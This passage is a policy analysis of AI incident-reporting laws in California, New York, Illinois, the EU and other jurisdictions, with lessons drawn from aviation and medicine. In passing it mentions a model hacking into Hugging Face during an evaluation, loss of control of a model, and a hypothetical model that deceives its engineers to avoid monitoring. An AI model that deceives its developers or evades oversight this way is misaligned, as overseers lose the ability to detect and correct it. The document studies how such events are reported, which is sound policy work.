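The California entries follow the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and the New York entries follow the amending bill on the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* page. Carahsoft, a supplier of technology to governments, summarises the Illinois duty. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that Illinois is the first state to require independent safety audits. The audits start in January 2028, a year after the reporting duty, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier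 AI Safety Law* (2026).

California counts four events as critical safety incidents. Two count only if they kill or injure someone: theft of or tampering with model weights, and loss of control of a model. The other two are large-scale harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Under California's law, the Hugging Face break-in could be reportable only as deception. The law excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, but ExploitGym measured hacking, so that exclusion might not apply. The state would still have to show the increase in catastrophic risk that the law requires. A single suicide after conversations with a chatbot would probably not be reportable in California, but the model's provider might have to report it in the EU.

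Some recent papers undercount these laws. In July 2025, Wei and Heim found reporting mandates only in China and the EU, but California adopted one two months later. Mengesha and colleagues wrote that, as of May 2026, only the EU and California required AI-specific incident reports. New York's law had already been signed in December 2025 and amended in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. New York's reporting duty had not yet started, but China's had applied since 2023, if a report of illegal content counts as an incident report. Illinois followed with its own law in July 2026.

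*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) makes a smaller error in describing SB 53 as requiring a report of stolen weights if the theft causes property damage. The property damage wording comes from the statute's chapter on whistleblowers, while the chapter on reporting mentions only death and bodily injury.

The 2024 federal bills that Wei and Heim list would have created or explored voluntary reporting through NIST, the US standards institute. The whistleblower bill now before Congress would protect employees who report dangers but would not oblige companies to report incidents. California and New York have prepared for a federal duty. Each can accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal rule, though New York would still want copies of the reports. The state laws are fairly secure until Congress acts. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency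 Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that overriding them generally takes an act of Congress, despite an executive order of December 2025.

### Twenty jurisdictions without a leading developer

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for rules on general-purpose AI in the EU and nineteen countries, excluding the United States and China. Of its 105 records on serious-incident reporting, 27 describe a provision that imposes or recommends some form of reporting, and the other 78 record that the search found none.

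Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own. France and Germany rely on EU law. The others are Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates.

Schwab and colleagues argue that an enforceable duty needs a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. Only three of the 27 provisions state both a deadline and a consequence. Two are in the EU AI Act, and the third is a Brazilian rule that gives public bodies 72 hours to report harm from generative AI in the courts. Nineteen provisions state no consequence at all.

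India, Israel and South Korea mostly route AI incident reports through channels built for other problems, such as cyberattacks or money laundering. This is quick to set up because the regulator already knows the companies and has powers over them. But an AI failure that causes no data breach, outage or suspicious payment may not trigger the existing duty, however serious it is. Israel has partly solved this by telling financial firms to report suspicions that involve deepfakes or generative AI.

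The mapping is a working draft, and the researchers used AI models to extract much of the material. They counted only duties triggered by serious harm that has already occurred, so the count could have left out a separate duty to report near misses. But they also looked at near misses and found no binding duty to report them.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) examined public information on 24 countries up to the end of August. It found that fewer than 30% of them, at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

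### Who should report

Developers are the obvious choice to report incidents because they are few, they understand their models, and they can correct a fault for every customer at once. But they may be the last to hear about a fault. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who reported a faulty product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. If a bank's chatbot gives dangerous advice, the customer will probably complain to the bank, and the model's developer may never find out.

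Having more people and organizations report incidents helps fill gaps in the data. US aviation authorities receive reports of an estimated 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Most come through one system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff alone supply 7% of the reports and add details to another 7%.

More reporters also mean more duplicate reports and more work sorting them. California and New York compromise by letting anyone report a critical safety incident but requiring only developers to do so. The state offices must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review reports from the public.

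Lawmakers also have to decide which developers to include. A threshold based on computing power is easy to check, but it misses a model that reaches the same abilities with less computation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and recommends that policymakers be ready to change what a threshold measures as well as its value. SB 53 requires a state department to review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

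### Whether companies notice their own incidents

A reporting duty on companies works only if they find out what happened. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examined 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, selected from 1,365 records after excluding cases such as scams, deliberate misuse and copyright disputes. A program then searched the reports for signs that companies had met nine requirements from the AI Act, the GDPR and a voluntary US framework.

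Companies' own monitoring detected only 24 of the 480 incidents, or 5%. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits revealed the rest. The researchers found no evidence of a report for 82.9% of the incidents to which they applied Article 73.

This figure does not measure how often companies broke the law. The Commission reads Article 73 as not yet binding anyone in practice, and a news article would rarely mention a confidential report. The 5% is also probably too low, because companies can fix some faults before the public hears of them.

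Mumtaz and colleagues also emphasise that 87.5% of the incidents companies detected themselves showed at least partial compliance with the AI Act's monitoring duty, compared with 5.3% of the others. They warn that well-run companies may simply be better at both detecting incidents and complying. Their measure also made incidents that companies found themselves likely to score well, because it used the way an incident came to light as one sign of monitoring. The study supports giving outsiders a way to report, but it cannot show how much compliance would improve with better monitoring.

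### Which events to include

A narrow reporting trigger is easy to apply and keeps the number of reports small, while a broad one gives earlier warning but leaves more room for argument. When US rules were unclear about which safety documents carmakers had to hand over, some manufacturers denied that the faults were defects or were related to safety. One of them later recalled its cars for the fault it had disputed.

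Precise wording can also leave a gap. Some US states exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting rules, so companies did not report breaches even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. In a study that Wei and Heim cite, states that closed this gap had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

Opponents of broad duties argue that authorities would receive too many trivial reports to handle. Hospital data partly support them. In one study, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and under 1% caused major harm. At those rates, an authority that received 10,000 reports would find fewer than 100 cases of major harm. At ten minutes per report, reading them all would take nearly 1,700 hours, roughly one employee's working year.

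A hospital can reasonably pay one person to review incident reports, but AI could produce far more of them because software can flag thousands of conversations a day. Other industries usually make reports of severe harm compulsory and keep a voluntary channel for most near misses. AI companies could also send monthly totals of minor near misses with a sample of cases, which would show trends without requiring a separate form for every wrong answer.

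Some dangers justify an individual report before anyone suffers harm. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* proposes three conditions: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and the harm that follows. The theft of a model that could help build a biological weapon would probably meet all three. Under California's rule on stolen weights, the developer would not have to report the theft until it led to a death or injury, which the developer might never learn about.

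South Korea's guidelines for the financial sector go further than the rules in California or the EU by asking firms to report as soon as an AI incident that could threaten the financial system "may occur". But the guidelines are voluntary and cover only one industry.

### How fast

An early report lets an authority warn others while the danger lasts, but it is also more likely to be wrong, and it takes engineers away from fixing the problem. Wei and Heim suggest that a short first report, followed by a fuller one, may suit severe AI incidents. The EU's rules already work this way. California and New York allow a developer to amend its first report but do not require it to, so a company could file a short description on time and never explain the cause.

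When a reporting period starts can matter as much as how long it lasts. Suppose that at noon on Monday 1 March 2027, engineers find strong evidence that a model has deceived them to avoid monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. New York's deadline would be noon on Thursday. California's would be 16 March if finding the evidence counts as "discovering" the incident, a term SB 53 does not define. If the company took three weeks to confirm the deception, it might argue that California's 15 days began only then. New York's period starts once the company has enough facts for a reasonable belief, which leaves much less room for that argument.

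Developers may follow the shortest deadline everywhere. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the three state laws to work as a national standard, because the leading developers operate in all three states.

### Who should receive the report

A regulator that receives reports can act on them immediately, but companies may be franker with an agency that cannot punish them. The states have chosen different recipients. California uses its emergency office, which can forward reports to other state agencies. New York uses an office within its financial regulator and charges large developers for the cost. Illinois sends reports to both its emergency agency and the attorney general, who enforces the penalties.

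Regulators can have their own reasons to avoid bad news, since a rise in reports may make them look ineffective. Wei and Heim consider non-regulatory agencies better protected from that pressure. But such an agency needs a regulator's help to stop a dangerous product, which can delay the response in an emergency.

Having to report to several recipients also creates extra work. Twenty-two US federal agencies run at least 45 cyber incident reporting requirements, some of which overlap. By contrast, companies can report environmental and rail accidents by calling a single national centre, which passes each report to the right agency. A similar centre for AI could also compare reports from different developers. Schwab and colleagues found no law in their sample that gives any body this job, so two companies could report the same fault without anyone connecting the cases.

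Incident reports must contain similar information to be comparable. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a common framework for AI incident reporting in 2025. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the OECD intends it as a benchmark across countries and industries. The framework provides a shared format and uses the OECD's definition of an AI incident, which covers harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property, communities and the environment. It does not require anyone to report incidents.

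The framework also leaves out near misses, because that definition does. Wei and Heim add that companies may be slow to adopt common formats. Practice is far from a shared standard. California's form, for example, has to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer can complete it quickly, but an authority could not use it to compare causes or count victims.

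### Confidential or public

Publishing reports would let customers avoid a faulty product and let researchers check how the company responded. It could also expose trade secrets or show attackers how to repeat a break-in. California and New York exempt developers' reports from their public-records laws and instead publish anonymised summaries every year, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

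A summary protects companies, but it may tell readers very little. If there are only five major developers, a description detailed enough to help the others will probably identify the company that had the incident. A better compromise would be to send technical details in confidence to every developer that might have the same fault, and to publish the kind of harm and the correction once the danger has passed.

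Individuals need more protection than companies because they risk their jobs. Wei and Heim note that some stay silent even when they can report anonymously, because they still fear being identified.

### Penalties and protection

California can fine a large developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million, up to $1 million for each failure to report. New York and Illinois can fine large developers up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. In California and New York, smaller developers have the same duty to report but do not face these fines.

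A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, and 0.01% for one with $10 billion. Suppose the larger company expects that reporting an incident will lead to lawsuits costing $20 million. Paying the fine would be cheaper, even if the state were certain to discover the failure to report. The EU's maximum fine for model providers, 3% of turnover, would be $300 million for this company, which is more than the lawsuits would cost.

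A report can become evidence against the company that files it, and higher fines do not remove that risk. Wei and Heim find that fear of liability is one of the most common reasons for not reporting. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers could not obtain the reports for a lawsuit. Some companies also keep fewer records because they fear liability, which leaves investigators with less evidence when something goes wrong.

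SB 53 does little to remove this fear. It exempts reports from public-records requests but does not bar their use in court or in enforcement.

Lawmakers could make an incident report inadmissible in court while leaving the company liable for the conduct it describes. Courts could still order the company to hand over its original logs, so a victim's case would be largely unaffected, provided the company had to keep those logs.

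Full immunity would go too far when the harm is serious. Wei and Heim cite a study of US laws that require companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. These laws reduced identity theft complaints by an average of 10.1%, possibly because companies took more care when they expected consequences.

Near misses are different because nobody has suffered a loss. Wei and Heim write that researchers broadly agree that people who report their own near misses should not face punishment. India's AI guidelines extend this approach to a planned national database, where companies would face no penalty for what they report.

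### What aviation and medicine can teach

The best-known confidential system is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots and other aviation workers send accounts of errors and near misses to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes names and, with some exceptions, the aviation regulator cannot use the reports for enforcement. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975 and has revealed hazards that other sources missed. The number of reports is good evidence that people will report if they feel safe, but it does not show how many accidents the reports prevented.

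The American railway regulator set up a similar confidential programme, also run by NASA, but confidentiality alone did not persuade most railway companies to join. Only 23 of about 800 did, and some later left because they thought the programme did not work.

In medicine, voluntary reporting has supplied much less of the data. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers of medical devices submit 90% of the reports in the main US database for drugs and devices, because the law requires them to. Doctors, patients and all other reporters supply the rest. The figure doesn't account for unreported injuries, but the survey of physicians suggests that fear of lawsuits keeps some of them hidden. Reports from outside the industry can still be valuable. In a study of one emergency department, patients, families and risk managers helped identify incidents beyond those that staff reported.

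AI regulators could copy several of these features. A neutral agency could collect reports of near misses, as NASA does, while a regulator receives compulsory reports of severe harm. The agency could also send developers regular safety bulletins, so that those who report see some benefit.

Other features of aviation reporting would be harder to transfer to AI. Aviation has strong unions, which help run some of its voluntary programmes, while the AI industry has almost none. AI developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to share information about their models. An anonymised pilot's report could come from any of thousands of pilots, but a report about an unusual model may point to one company. Harm from general-purpose AI also appears in many industries, so no single profession sees most of it.

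Repairs also differ between aviation and AI. An airline that learns of a worn part can replace it and inspect the same part on other aircraft, but a model trained to refuse known prompts may still answer new ones. A neutral agency for AI would therefore need to collect the results of repairs as well as descriptions of incidents, so that other developers don't copy a fix that failed.
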